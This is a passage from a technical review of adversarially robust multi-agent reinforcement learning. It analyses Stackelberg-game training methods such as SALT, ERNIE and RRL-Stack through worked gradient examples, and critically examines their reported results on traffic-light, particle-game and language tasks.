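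*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) correctly concludes that a robust equilibrium need not exist, but its proof also has a gap. In the paper's game, two agents each choose between two actions. In state 1 they earn 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their actions differ. Success keeps them in the same state, and failure sends them to the other. The adversaries can show the agents either state.

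The proof assumes that, in equilibrium, the agents' actions must always match in state 1 and always differ in state 2, which no single policy can achieve. But if both agents choose between the actions with equal probability, their actions match half the time, and no agent or adversary can change this by acting alone. Random choice is therefore a robust equilibrium, with a value of 50 from both states at $\gamma=0.99$. This proof fails, but the three-state example provides a valid one.

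The two-agent game also shows that an equilibrium can be a poor goal for a team. If play starts in state 1, the agents can earn 100 by always choosing the same fixed action, and no adversary can prevent it. Neither agent can reach that outcome from the random equilibrium by changing only its own policy.

Han and colleagues propose a better target for teams with a shared reward, which they call a robust agent policy. It maximises the return under the strongest attack, averaged over the starting states:

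$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_\rho V^{\pi,\rho}(s_0)\Big].$$

As in the single-agent case, such a policy always exists when states and actions are finite.

Either solution is hard to find. The Q-learning method of He and colleagues stores a value for every combination of agents' and adversaries' actions. With ten states, two actions per agent and two per adversary, four agents need 10,240 entries and ten agents need about 105 million. Each update also requires solving a game with $2N$ players.

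Both groups therefore also developed versions with neural networks. In Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, each agent has an actor, a critic and an adversary network. Gradient steps train the actors to raise the estimated return and the adversaries to lower it, but such training is not guaranteed to find the robust agent policy.

Adversaries that target the return can exploit coordination failures, such as by sending both robots to the same landmark. ERNIE instead searches separately for the largest change in each robot's output. But learned adversaries add more networks that change during training. They may also lower clean reward, as Li and colleagues found with single agents.

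## Training as a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it before responding. Heinrich von Stackelberg developed the idea to describe two firms competing in a market. Bukharin and colleagues borrowed the approach from SALT and used it in ERNIE because training with the smoothness penalty was unstable.

### The value of committing first

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game in which moving first helps. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

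| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays top, because its payoff is 1 higher than from bottom whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is left, so the leader gets 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the leader instead commits to bottom and the follower can see this, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3.

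The leader can do even better by randomising. If it commits to playing top with probability $p$, the follower prefers right as long as $p < 1/2$, and the leader's expected payoff is $3+p$. At $p = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent, and the leader's expected payoff is 3.5 if the follower picks right but only 1.5 if it picks left.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to the leader, and the leader has chosen the strategy that serves it best once it allows for that response. In training, the leader sets the parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $F$, and the follower picks a perturbation $\delta$ to raise its own payoff $G$:

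$$\min_\theta F(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)), \qquad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\max_\delta G(\theta,\delta).$$

The game is zero-sum if $G=F$, because the follower then gains exactly what the leader loses. How the follower breaks ties doesn't affect the leader in this case, since responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) point this out for games with a single follower in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*.

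### Two games with the same name

In SALT and ERNIE, the leader chooses the policy's parameters and the follower chooses a perturbation of one observation. Each observation in a training batch has its own follower, which lasts for one update and seeks to increase the divergence between the policy's outputs on the original and perturbed observations. The leader's loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times that divergence. The ordinary loss does not depend on the perturbation, so the game is in effect zero-sum.

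Other work uses "Stackelberg game" for a game between a deployed policy and an attacker. The designer fixes the policy, and the attacker then learns to lower its return over whole episodes. The learned adversaries of Zhang and colleagues fit this description, although their paper does not use the term. Finding a best response in this game takes a separate reinforcement learning run, whereas SALT's follower needs only a few gradient steps. The attacker also targets return rather than divergence, and as the earlier cliff example showed, a policy that does well on divergence may do badly on return.

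### The Stackelberg gradient

Write $D(\theta,\delta)$ for the divergence at one observation. In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, the follower starts from a small random perturbation $\delta^0$ and takes $K$ steps of projected gradient ascent:

$$\delta^{k}=\Pi\big(\delta^{k-1}+\eta\,\nabla_\delta D(\theta,\delta^{k-1})\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects onto the allowed region. Bukharin and colleagues write the same step without $\Pi$. They define the penalty with a perturbation radius and say their experiments bound the perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the omission may be shorthand.

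The starting perturbation does not depend on $\theta$, but each later one does, because the policy determines which way is uphill and how steep the climb is. The final perturbation is therefore a function $\delta^K(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}D\big(\theta,\delta^K(\theta)\big)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{leader term}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial D}{\partial\delta}}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

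The Stackelberg gradient of the penalty is the sum of a leader term and an interaction term. The leader term treats the perturbation as a constant, and ordinary adversarial regularisation uses only this term. The interaction term measures how much the divergence would change through the policy's effect on the perturbation that the search finds.

Unrolling means differentiating through the follower's steps one at a time. While the perturbation stays inside the allowed region,

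$$\frac{d\delta^{k}}{d\theta}=(I+\eta H)\,\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}+\eta M,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $D$ with respect to $\delta$, and $M$ contains the derivatives of $\nabla_\delta D$ with respect to $\theta$, both at $\delta^{k-1}$. The recursion starts from zero. If the projection changes the perturbation, its derivative multiplies the right-hand side.

For a policy with 50 inputs and 100,000 parameters, $d\delta^K/d\theta$ has five million entries, but training needs only its product with the vector $\partial D/\partial\delta$. A program can compute this product by working backwards through the search. It starts with $v=\partial D/\partial\delta$ at the final perturbation. At each step it adds $\eta M^\top v$ to the interaction term, then replaces $v$ with $v+\eta Hv$. The second of these needs a Hessian-vector product, which two gradients approximate:

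$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla_\delta D(\theta,\delta+hv)-\nabla_\delta D(\theta,\delta-hv)}{2h},$$

with $h$ a small number. Taking the gradients with respect to $\theta$ at the same two points gives $M^\top v$.

According to both papers, the extra computation is two backward passes through the network. That is right for one ascent step, but a search of $K$ steps needs about $2K$ passes. In a task with three agents, ERNIE took 1.83 seconds per 50 episodes, compared with 1.13 for MADDPG without a penalty. The difference includes both the search and the unrolling.

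### A worked example

Take a policy with one input, whose mean action is $\theta$ times that input and whose standard deviation is 1. The KL divergence is

$$D=\tfrac12(\theta\delta)^2.$$

Let $\theta=2$, $\delta^0=0.05$, $\eta=0.1$ and $K=1$. The gradient with respect to $\delta$ is $\theta^2\delta^0=0.2$, so the follower moves to $\delta^1=0.07$. The leader term is $\theta(\delta^1)^2=0.0098$. The follower's step is $\delta^1=\delta^0(1+\eta\theta^2)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $2\eta\theta\delta^0=0.02$. The interaction term is this derivative multiplied by $\partial D/\partial\delta=\theta^2\delta^1=0.28$, which gives 0.0056. The Stackelberg gradient is the sum of the two terms, 0.0154, about 57% larger than the ordinary gradient.

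If the perturbation radius is 0.06, the projection reduces the follower's perturbation from 0.07 to 0.06. It would still be 0.06 if $\theta$ changed slightly, so $d\delta^1/d\theta$ is zero and the interaction term vanishes. The leader term is now 0.0072, which is the exact gradient of the worst-case penalty.

With a radius of 0.1, the follower needs three steps to reach the limit:

| Steps | Perturbation | Leader term | Interaction term |
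|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.0098 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.0192 | 0.0220 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.0200 | 0 |

The worst-case penalty has a gradient of 0.02 here. After two steps, the leader term is already close to that value, while the Stackelberg gradient, which adds the interaction term, is about twice as large. Adding this term does not, in general, bring training closer to minimising the worst case.

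Without the projection, the interaction term would never vanish. In this example, it would be $0.57K$ times the leader term after $K$ steps, or 5.7 times after ten. The divergence has no maximum when the perturbation is unbounded, so more steps take the follower further out. ERNIE's formula as printed therefore behaves quite differently from SALT's once the search is long enough to reach the radius.

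### Does ordinary training treat the players as equals?

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* argues for SALT by contrasting it with ordinary adversarial regularisation, in which it says the two players have "the same priority" and neither knows the other's strategy. Bukharin and colleagues similarly write that the policy and the perturbation "hold equal positions" in the ordinary game and that Stackelberg training gives the policy an advantage.

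*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes adversarial training as a sequential game. The minimum over the model is written before the maximum over the noise, so the model is chosen first and the attacker chooses its noise in response. The global solution of such a problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The ordinary smoothness penalty has the same form, and the ordinary algorithm follows the same order because it searches for each perturbation against the current policy.

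The order of moves can matter even in a zero-sum game. If the loss is convex in the leader's choice and concave in the follower's, the result is the same whoever moves first, but neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Jin and colleagues give the example of $\sin(x+y)$, where one player chooses $x$ to minimise the function and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The second player can always reach its optimum, so the value is 1 if $x$ is chosen first and −1 if $y$ is. In any zero-sum game, a player does at least as well by moving second as by moving first. The advantage of leading in the payoff table depended on the players having partly compatible interests, but the policy and the perturbation in SALT have opposing objectives.

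Another example from the same paper shows why ordinary training already allows for the follower's reply. The leader wants to make

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

small, and the follower wants to make it large. The follower's best reply is $y=2.5x$, which turns the function into $5.25x^2$. A leader who allows for the reply therefore faces a slope of 10.5 at $x=1$. The ordinary gradient, which treats $y$ as a constant 2.5, is $-2x+5y=10.5$ as well. Anticipating the reply adds nothing, because at the follower's best reply a small change in $y$ has no effect on $f$.

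This is the envelope theorem, or Danskin's theorem in optimisation. If a single perturbation maximises the divergence and the loss is smooth in $\theta$, the gradient of the worst-case penalty is the leader term alone. When this perturbation lies inside the allowed region, $\partial D/\partial\delta$ is zero. When it lies on the boundary, the divergence may still rise outwards, but the perturbation can move only along the boundary, where the divergence is flat to first order. The interaction term is therefore zero in both cases. The result also holds with ties if every tied perturbation gives the same gradient, as $\delta=0.1$ and $\delta=-0.1$ do in the worked example.

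The Stackelberg formulation therefore changes training only when the search stops short of the maximum. The linear policy used earlier, which triples one input and leaves another unchanged, shows how quickly the difference can disappear. With a radius of 0.1 and the same start and step size as before, the derivatives with respect to the larger weight are:

| Ascent steps | KL divergence found | Leader term | Interaction term | Sum |
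|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.121 |

The exact gradient is 0.120. The perturbation has reached the $\ell_2$ limit in all three rows, but its direction is still turning towards the sensitive input, so the interaction term approaches zero only as the search finishes. The interaction term brings the total closer to the exact gradient at three steps but moves it further away at six.

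Jin and colleagues also prove that ordinary training tolerates some error in the search. Suppose each search finds a perturbation whose loss is within $\nu$ of the maximum. Gradient descent on the leader's loss, treating that perturbation as a constant, then approaches a point where a smoothed version of the worst-case loss is nearly flat. One part of the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, and the other is proportional to $\nu$. The guarantee is weak if searches find losses far below the maximum, such as when one returns a penalty of 0 instead of 400 for the steep traffic controller.

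### When several perturbations tie for worst

Even an exact search for the worst-case perturbation can mislead training when more than one perturbation maximises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) derived a corollary of Danskin's theorem stating that a nonzero negative gradient at any worst-case perturbation is a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

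For example, suppose an overcount and an undercount of the queue tie for the largest change in the policy's output. The penalty for the overcount has gradient $(2,1)$ with respect to two parameters, and the penalty for the undercount has gradient $(-2,1)$. A step of size $t$ against the first gradient lowers the overcount penalty by $5t$ but raises the undercount penalty, and therefore the worst-case penalty, by $3t$. A step against $(0,1)$, the average of the two gradients, would lower both penalties.

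Latorre and colleagues' remedy works in the same way. It collects several adversarial examples and looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent of the worst-case loss. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the method increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than ordinary adversarial training. But the ordinary method still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and current theory does not explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts the remedy to language models.

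Unrolling does not solve this problem. Its interaction term is zero at an exact maximum, so it takes the same wrong step as ordinary training.

Ties also explain why training can fail to converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when a linear classifier and an attacker take turns playing their best responses, they may never converge. This can happen even though the game has a unique pure-strategy equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust. The policy with weights of 1.01 and 1.00 in the previous section has a similar problem, because its worst perturbation keeps switching between inputs.

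### The case for unrolling an unfinished search

The best reply to the envelope argument is that practical searches always stop before reaching the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, but adds that adversarial training seems to work well anyway. When the search stops early, the penalty that training computes is $D(\theta,\delta^K(\theta))$, and only the Stackelberg gradient is its true gradient.

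Training on the unrolled penalty could be steadier. A sufficiently small step against the gradient of a smooth function lowers it, so this training cannot cycle if the steps are small and the data stay the same. The ordinary update has no such guarantee because it may not be the gradient of any function. For a true gradient, the effect of the second weight on the first component must equal the effect of the first weight on the second component. In the two-input example after three ascent steps, the ordinary update violates this condition, with one effect 1.6 times the other. The guarantee is weaker in reinforcement learning, since each update under either method also changes which observations the agent receives.

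Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which anticipating the follower prevents divergence. The leader picks $x$ to make $xy$ large, the follower picks $y$ to make it small, and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 from $x=y=0.5$. With simultaneous steps, the pair spirals away from the equilibrium at zero, and its distance from zero grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in 50 steps. If the leader instead accounts for the follower's next step by maximising $x(y-0.1x)$, the distance shrinks to 0.502. The follower in this example continues from its previous position, as an attacker with its own network would, whereas SALT draws a new starting perturbation for each update, so its follower has no earlier position from which to continue a spiral.

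SALT deliberately limits its search to one ascent step for translation and two for other language tasks. It aims for accuracy on clean text, and the paper argues that long searches produce perturbations strong enough to keep the model from fitting its data. The printed settings for German–English translation suggest that the follower's perturbation stays very small. Its starting value has a standard deviation of 0.0001 in each component, so for a sentence that the network represents by 10,000 numbers, its length is about 0.01. With Adam, one of SALT's two optimiser options, the first step changes each component by at most about 0.0001, which adds at most about 0.01 to the length. The total is well below the radius of 0.3, so the projection would never act, which may be why SALT's results on this dataset hardly depended on the radius.

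Adam also weakens the interaction term. Its first step moves each component of the perturbation by nearly the same distance whatever the size of the gradient, unless the gradient is so small that it is comparable with the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. A small change in $\theta$ therefore barely alters the perturbation. SALT's results were almost the same with plain gradient ascent, which lacks this property, so it is unclear how much of SALT's improvement the interaction term explains.

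In a robustness method such as ERNIE, a longer search gives a better estimate of the worst case but shrinks the interaction term, so unrolling has less effect. Unrolling has more effect when the search is short, but the policy is then protected against weaker perturbations.

Unrolling can also reward a policy for making the search fail instead of for becoming smoother. Suppose the steep traffic controller faces an averaged queue of 8.5 with a radius of 1, and the search starts at a reading of 9.2. The green time starts to rise at nine cars, so the search climbs to 9.5 and finds a penalty of 400. If the rise instead began at 9.3 and still finished at ten, the search would start where the curve is flat and find a penalty of zero. The true penalty, at 9.5, would be about 131, and the slope would be steeper than before. On a smoothed version of this curve, the interaction term pushes training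 toward this change because it includes the effect of the search stalling. The leader term counts only the real improvement at 9.5.

Another reason for caution comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator that tries to tell its images from real ones. Researchers tried unrolling the discriminator's updates, but later studies found that this did not always improve training. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* attributes the problem to the discriminator's many parameters, which make the unrolled gradients noisy, and argues that perturbations of a single input have far fewer dimensions. Observations in control tasks usually have even fewer, so this objection applies even less to ERNIE.

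### Results on language tasks

SALT's experiments covered translation and language understanding. The table compares SALT with SMART, which uses the ordinary penalty, and with a model trained without a penalty. The first row gives the average score on the development set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The other rows give BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

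| Task | No penalty | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |

On GLUE, the smaller BERT model trained with SALT outscored the larger BERT model trained without a penalty, which averaged 84.0. The improvement over plain training was largest on the smallest datasets, and it was larger on the three translation tasks with little training data than on English to German, which had 4.5 million sentence pairs.

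The translation results are the stronger comparison with SMART, because the SALT paper ran both methods itself and averaged the results on the three smaller tasks over three runs. For GLUE, it took SMART's scores from the original SMART paper and reported SALT's best result on each dataset. SMART also limits each update, so the methods differ by more than the interaction term. RTE has 276 development examples, so SALT's lead of 1.7 points there amounts to about five examples. On GLUE's hidden test set, SALT scored 82.0 and the competing method FreeLB scored 81.2, but the paper gives no test score for SMART.

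In two of the tasks, SALT also reached a lower loss than SMART on its training data, and the paper takes this as evidence that the leader's advantage lets the model fit clean text better. In the worked example, however, the interaction term has the same sign as the leader term, so at a given penalty weight it smooths the policy more and would leave less freedom to fit the data. A large network can instead find a better compromise or learn to make the search less effective. The training loss alone does not distinguish these explanations. A cleaner test is to remove only the interaction term, as Bukharin and colleagues did for teams of agents.

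### Attackers with their own goals

If the follower's goal is not simply the opposite of the leader's, the interaction term can remain even after a perfect search. In the earlier one-input policy, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta\delta)^2$. If an attacker maximises $\theta\delta$, the amount by which it shifts the action, minus a penalty of $\tfrac12\delta^2$ on the size of its perturbation, its best choice is $\delta=\theta$. At $\theta=2$, the leader term and the interaction term are both 8, so ordinary training would miss half of the gradient. The envelope theorem does not apply because the attacker's maximum is not a maximum of the leader's loss.

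In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, a paper on image classification, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute the limited robustness of existing methods to the zero-sum formulation. They also link that formulation to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines during training while robustness on the training data keeps improving. They instead propose a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. BARPO, the 2025 remedy for overly cautious agents, is also not zero-sum, because its adversary maximises divergence while its agent maximises return.

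Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, apply the idea to a deployed policy and an attacker in a method called RRL-Stack. Their attacker controls the environment, for instance another driver's behaviour, and leaves the observations exact. Like the errors on the narrow bridge, a purely hostile attacker can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, so RRL-Stack also rewards the attacker for keeping the task solvable. With $\psi$ for the attacker's parameters and $J$ for the agent's expected return, the attacker maximises

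$$-\alpha\,J(\theta,\psi)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi),$$

where $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return that any agent could earn in the environment the attacker creates. RRL-Stack estimates this by training a second agent, the oracle, in that environment.

The following invented numbers show how $\alpha$ changes the attack when the agent has to merge onto a motorway. The last three columns give the attacker's payoff.

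| Other driver | Best possible return | Agent's return | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 100 | 90 | −90 | 5 | 100 |
| Drives aggressively | 80 | 30 | −30 | 25 | 80 |
| Blocks the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker blocks the lane at $\alpha=1$ and gives way at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it drives aggressively, because it is maximising the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. As the agent learns to handle an aggressive driver, its regret shrinks and the attacker has to find another way to challenge it.

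The extra term also makes the order of play matter. When the attacker has reached an interior best response for $\alpha$ above 0, the derivative of its payoff is zero, which means

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial\psi}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the right-hand side and the interaction term are both zero, as in any zero-sum game. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the interaction term is generally not zero, so the agent can gain by considering how its policy will change the attack. At $\alpha=0$ the attacker ignores the agent's policy, and the interaction term is zero again.

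Huang and colleagues adapt a known theorem to show that the agent does at least as well in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker always has exactly one best response. The agent can commit to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium that is best for it, and the attacker's only best response is then its own strategy from that equilibrium. In the payoff table at the start of this section, commitment raises the leader's return from 2 to at least 3. When the attacker has several best responses, Huang and colleagues define the equilibrium using the one that is worst for the agent.

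Their algorithm does not unroll the attacker's training steps. It assumes that the attacker has reached its best response and will keep the derivative of its payoff, written $G$, at zero when the policy changes. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2G}{\partial\psi^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2G}{\partial\psi\,\partial\theta}.$$

Inverting the matrix is slow for large networks because it has a row and a column for every attacker parameter. To make it invertible, the algorithm adds a constant $c$ to the diagonal of $-\partial^2G/\partial\psi^2$. For large $c$, the inverse is close to $1/c$ times the identity matrix, so the formula becomes the same as unrolling one attacker step of size $1/c$. For very large $c$, the interaction term disappears and ordinary policy-gradient training remains.

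In the motorway task, the purely hostile attacker learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane, and the agent trained against it drove to the end of the ramp. An agent trained without an attacker learned quickly but was unprepared for aggressive drivers. With $\alpha=0.5$, RRL-Stack's agent learned to enter the middle lane and then move immediately to the left lane, and it received much higher reward than the other two agents across a range of driver behaviour.

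The second task was a simulated lunar lander whose commands take effect late. RRL-Stack beat the other methods most clearly at delays of zero to three steps. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked best, while agents trained with 0 were fragile and those trained with 0.6 or more were overly cautious. An automatic rule for adjusting $\alpha$ during training did about as well as the best fixed values.

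Huang and colleagues also tested the gradient separately from the game. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.5 on the lander and compared their algorithm with two that omit the interaction term. One alternated single updates of agent and attacker, and the other gave the attacker three updates for each of the agent's. Over five training runs per method, the Stackelberg gradient made training steadier and reduced the variation in performance. All methods faced the same kind of attacker, so the improvement comes from how the agent learns, not from an easier opponent.

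## Results with teams of agents

Bukharin and colleagues trained their ERNIE teams in unperturbed simulators, where the agents acted only on true observations. They then tested the teams with noisy sensors, faster cars, different roads or faulty teammates. Most results are averages over five training runs.

### Traffic lights

The main task was a two-by-two grid of crossroads with one agent per light. Each road was 400 metres long, 700 cars an hour entered on each incoming lane, and the lights made a decision every second. The reward for a light was

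$$v - 0.5\,(q + w + d) - 0.25\,e - f,$$

where $v$ is the number of cars that got through, $q$ the number queuing, $w$ their waiting time, $d$ the total delay and $e$ the number of emergency stops. The last term, $f$, is 1 if the light has just changed and 0 otherwise, so a light that flickers because of noise loses reward at every switch. Training lasted only five episodes of 3,000 seconds, just over four hours of simulated traffic.

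The table gives the average reward with COMA as the base algorithm, with standard deviations in brackets. "Ordinary gradient" means ERNIE without Stackelberg training.

| Test | COMA alone | ERNIE, ordinary gradient | ERNIE, Stackelberg gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact observations | −94.0 (7.3) | −83.1 (3.5) | −78.4 (3.1) |
| Observation noise of 0.1 | −108.1 (8.7) | −84.7 (6.2) | −86.4 (7.1) |
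| Observation noise of 1.0 | −113.2 (5.8) | −101.4 (3.1) | −102.5 (3.5) |
| Cars at 30 metres per second | −108.5 (4.0) | −91.7 (8.8) | −91.7 (6.8) |

ERNIE beat plain COMA in every test, but much of its lead was present without noise. Full ERNIE's reward was 15.6 higher with exact observations, 21.7 higher with noise of 0.1 and 10.8 higher with noise of 1.0. Its reward fell by 24.1 between exact observations and the larger noise, compared with 19.3 for plain COMA. The penalty therefore improved the policy overall but did not consistently reduce the reward lost to noise. This fits the single-agent results, where clean reward rose most when plain training did badly. Four hours of traffic may be too little to train plain COMA well.

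Ten further training runs per method, this time with QCOMBO, support the same conclusion. With either changed car speeds or noisy observations, the best runs of every method reached about the same reward, while ERNIE's worst runs were much better than QCOMBO's. Shen and colleagues likewise found that the penalty mainly improved the worst runs on two of their robots. A designer who can train many policies and keep the best would therefore gain less than the average improvement.

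ERNIE also kept QCOMBO's reward steadier when Bukharin and colleagues changed the road lengths or spread the traffic unevenly between lanes. When car speeds changed, QCOMBO with ERNIE beat plain QCOMBO at every perturbation radius and every number of ascent steps they tried, although they used only three random seeds for this comparison. In a separate test, they replaced a randomly chosen light's action with a harmful one 3 or 5 per cent of the time. ERNIE-A, the version that penalises changes in the joint action value, got a higher reward than the two methods they compared it with.

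Policies with 32 or 64 hidden units lost much more reward than those with 128 or 256 as test conditions moved further from training, even though Bukharin and colleagues had tuned the penalty so that all sizes did about equally well under mild changes. The two larger sizes were similarly robust. This agrees with their theorem on wide networks.

### Larger road networks

To test larger grids, Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained agents, using four sets for a four-by-four grid and nine for a six-by-six grid. The agents had no further training, so these tests measure how well the policies transfer to larger grids, not whether ERNIE can train 36 agents together.

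| Base algorithm and grid | No penalty | ERNIE, ordinary gradient | ERNIE, Stackelberg gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO, 4 × 4 | −401.6 (22.3) | −221.2 (13.9) | −217.2 (8.4) |
| QCOMBO, 6 × 6 | −320.7 (40.8) | −213.2 (14.0) | −152.6 (3.9) |
| COMA, 4 × 4 | −384.2 | −369.4 (6.0) | −394.1 (1.3) |
| COMA, 6 × 6 | −330.6 (5.7) | −319.2 (4.0) | −337.3 (3.9) |

With QCOMBO, the penalty roughly halved the losses, and these are the largest improvements in the paper. With COMA, full ERNIE did slightly worse than no penalty on both grids, and only the version with the ordinary gradient did better. Bukharin and colleagues write that both versions beat the baseline on larger networks, but their figures for COMA contradict this. They also report that ERNIE was more robust than the plain algorithms on an irregular two-by-two network from Atlanta.

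### The effect of Stackelberg training

The two tables isolate the effect of the interaction term better than the earlier language experiments with SALT, because the two versions of ERNIE differ only in the gradient. The results are mixed:

- On the six-by-six grid with QCOMBO, Stackelberg training raised the reward by 60.6, far more than the variation between runs. On the four-by-four grid it added only 4.0, which is within that variation.
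- With COMA and exact observations it added 4.7, about twice the standard error of the difference.
- In COMA's three perturbed tests on the original grid, the ordinary gradient was ahead by 1.7, 1.1 and 0.04, all well within the spread.
- On the larger grids with COMA, Stackelberg training lowered the reward by 24.7 and 18.1, clearly more than the spread.

Bukharin and colleagues argue that giving the policy a leader's advantage lets it fit the data better, which should help most when observations are exact or only lightly perturbed. COMA's result with exact observations supports this. They add that full ERNIE did better with a little noise, but at 0.1, the smallest noise level in their table, the ordinary gradient did slightly better.

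The other argument for Stackelberg training is that it is more stable. If so, repeated runs should give more similar results. The standard deviation was smaller with the Stackelberg gradient in six of the eight rows above, and the difference was largest on the six-by-six grid with QCOMBO, at 3.9 against 14.0. This is weak support, since a standard deviation from five runs is imprecise and several rows test the same trained policies.

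Stackelberg training matched or beat the ordinary gradient in every setting of the particle games described next, and beat it in the two traffic tests with ten runs per method. It seems to help with QCOMBO and MADDPG, but with COMA it helped only when test conditions matched training. The interaction term vanishes when the search for the worst perturbation finishes, so its effect should also depend on the number of ascent steps, and results from one setting may not carry over to another.

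### Particle games, drones and running costs

The particle games are small simulations in which agents move as points on a plane. Bukharin and colleagues used four: cooperative navigation, predator–prey, tag and a communication task. They added ERNIE to MADDPG and applied the penalty only to the cooperating agents, whose reward they measured. The opponents in the competitive games always had exact observations.

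As observation noise grew, ERNIE matched or outperformed plain MADDPG in all four games. M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG that trains each agent against worst-case actions by the others, also gave some protection against noisy observations, which surprised Bukharin and colleagues. They had written their own implementation of M3DDPG because the original used different software.

ERNIE also made a team of two simulated drones more robust to Gaussian noise on both drones' observations. The drones had to fly while staying close together, and the base algorithm was MAPPO. This shows that the penalty works with a fourth base algorithm, but a test with two agents and one task is little evidence about larger formations.

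In cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with plain MADDPG, 1.83 seconds with ERNIE (62 per cent longer) and 3.25 seconds with M3DDPG. At these rates, 15,000 episodes would take about 6, 9 and 16 minutes respectively. The times for ERNIE leave out the extra runs needed to find a good penalty weight, which Bukharin and colleagues chose by grid search.

### How demanding the tests were

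ERNIE searches for the worst perturbation, but most of the observation tests used random noise. The single-agent experiments showed that a policy can do well with random errors and still fail under attack. The results therefore show that ERNIE helps with ordinary sensor noise in these tasks, but not how well it withstands an attacker.

Bukharin and colleagues trained a baseline with a penalty on the change in output under a random Gaussian perturbation instead of the worst one. It did well when the test also used Gaussian noise but badly when car speeds changed. They suggest that changes in speed do not resemble Gaussian noise, whereas the worst-case penalty covers a wider range of changes.

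The baseline draws every component of its random perturbation from a standard normal distribution, apparently without scaling the perturbation to ERNIE's radius. With 16 inputs, its length is typically about 4. If ERNIE's radius were 0.1, the baseline's perturbations would be about 40 times as long, and penalising the response to them could make the traffic lights unresponsive to real changes in traffic. A fair test would use random and worst-case perturbations of the same length, as Miyato and colleagues did in 2015.

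Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) give further reason for caution in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 82,620 experiments with MADDPG, MAPPO and a related algorithm, on tasks with robot hands, quadcopters, traffic lights and power grids. Robustness to one kind of disturbance often failed to carry over to another. For example, a team that coped with wrong actions by all its members could still fail when one member's observations were noisy.

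They also found that in 9 of 18 tasks, settings such as learning rates and activation functions affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. One improved combination of settings raised robustness by 35 per cent on average, and by 66 per cent for methods already designed to be robust. Sharing one network between agents, a common practice, could reduce robustness. Stopping training early and using a higher learning rate for the critic consistently helped. A difference between two defences' results can therefore come from their settings, especially when developers tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

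### StarCraft battles under action attacks

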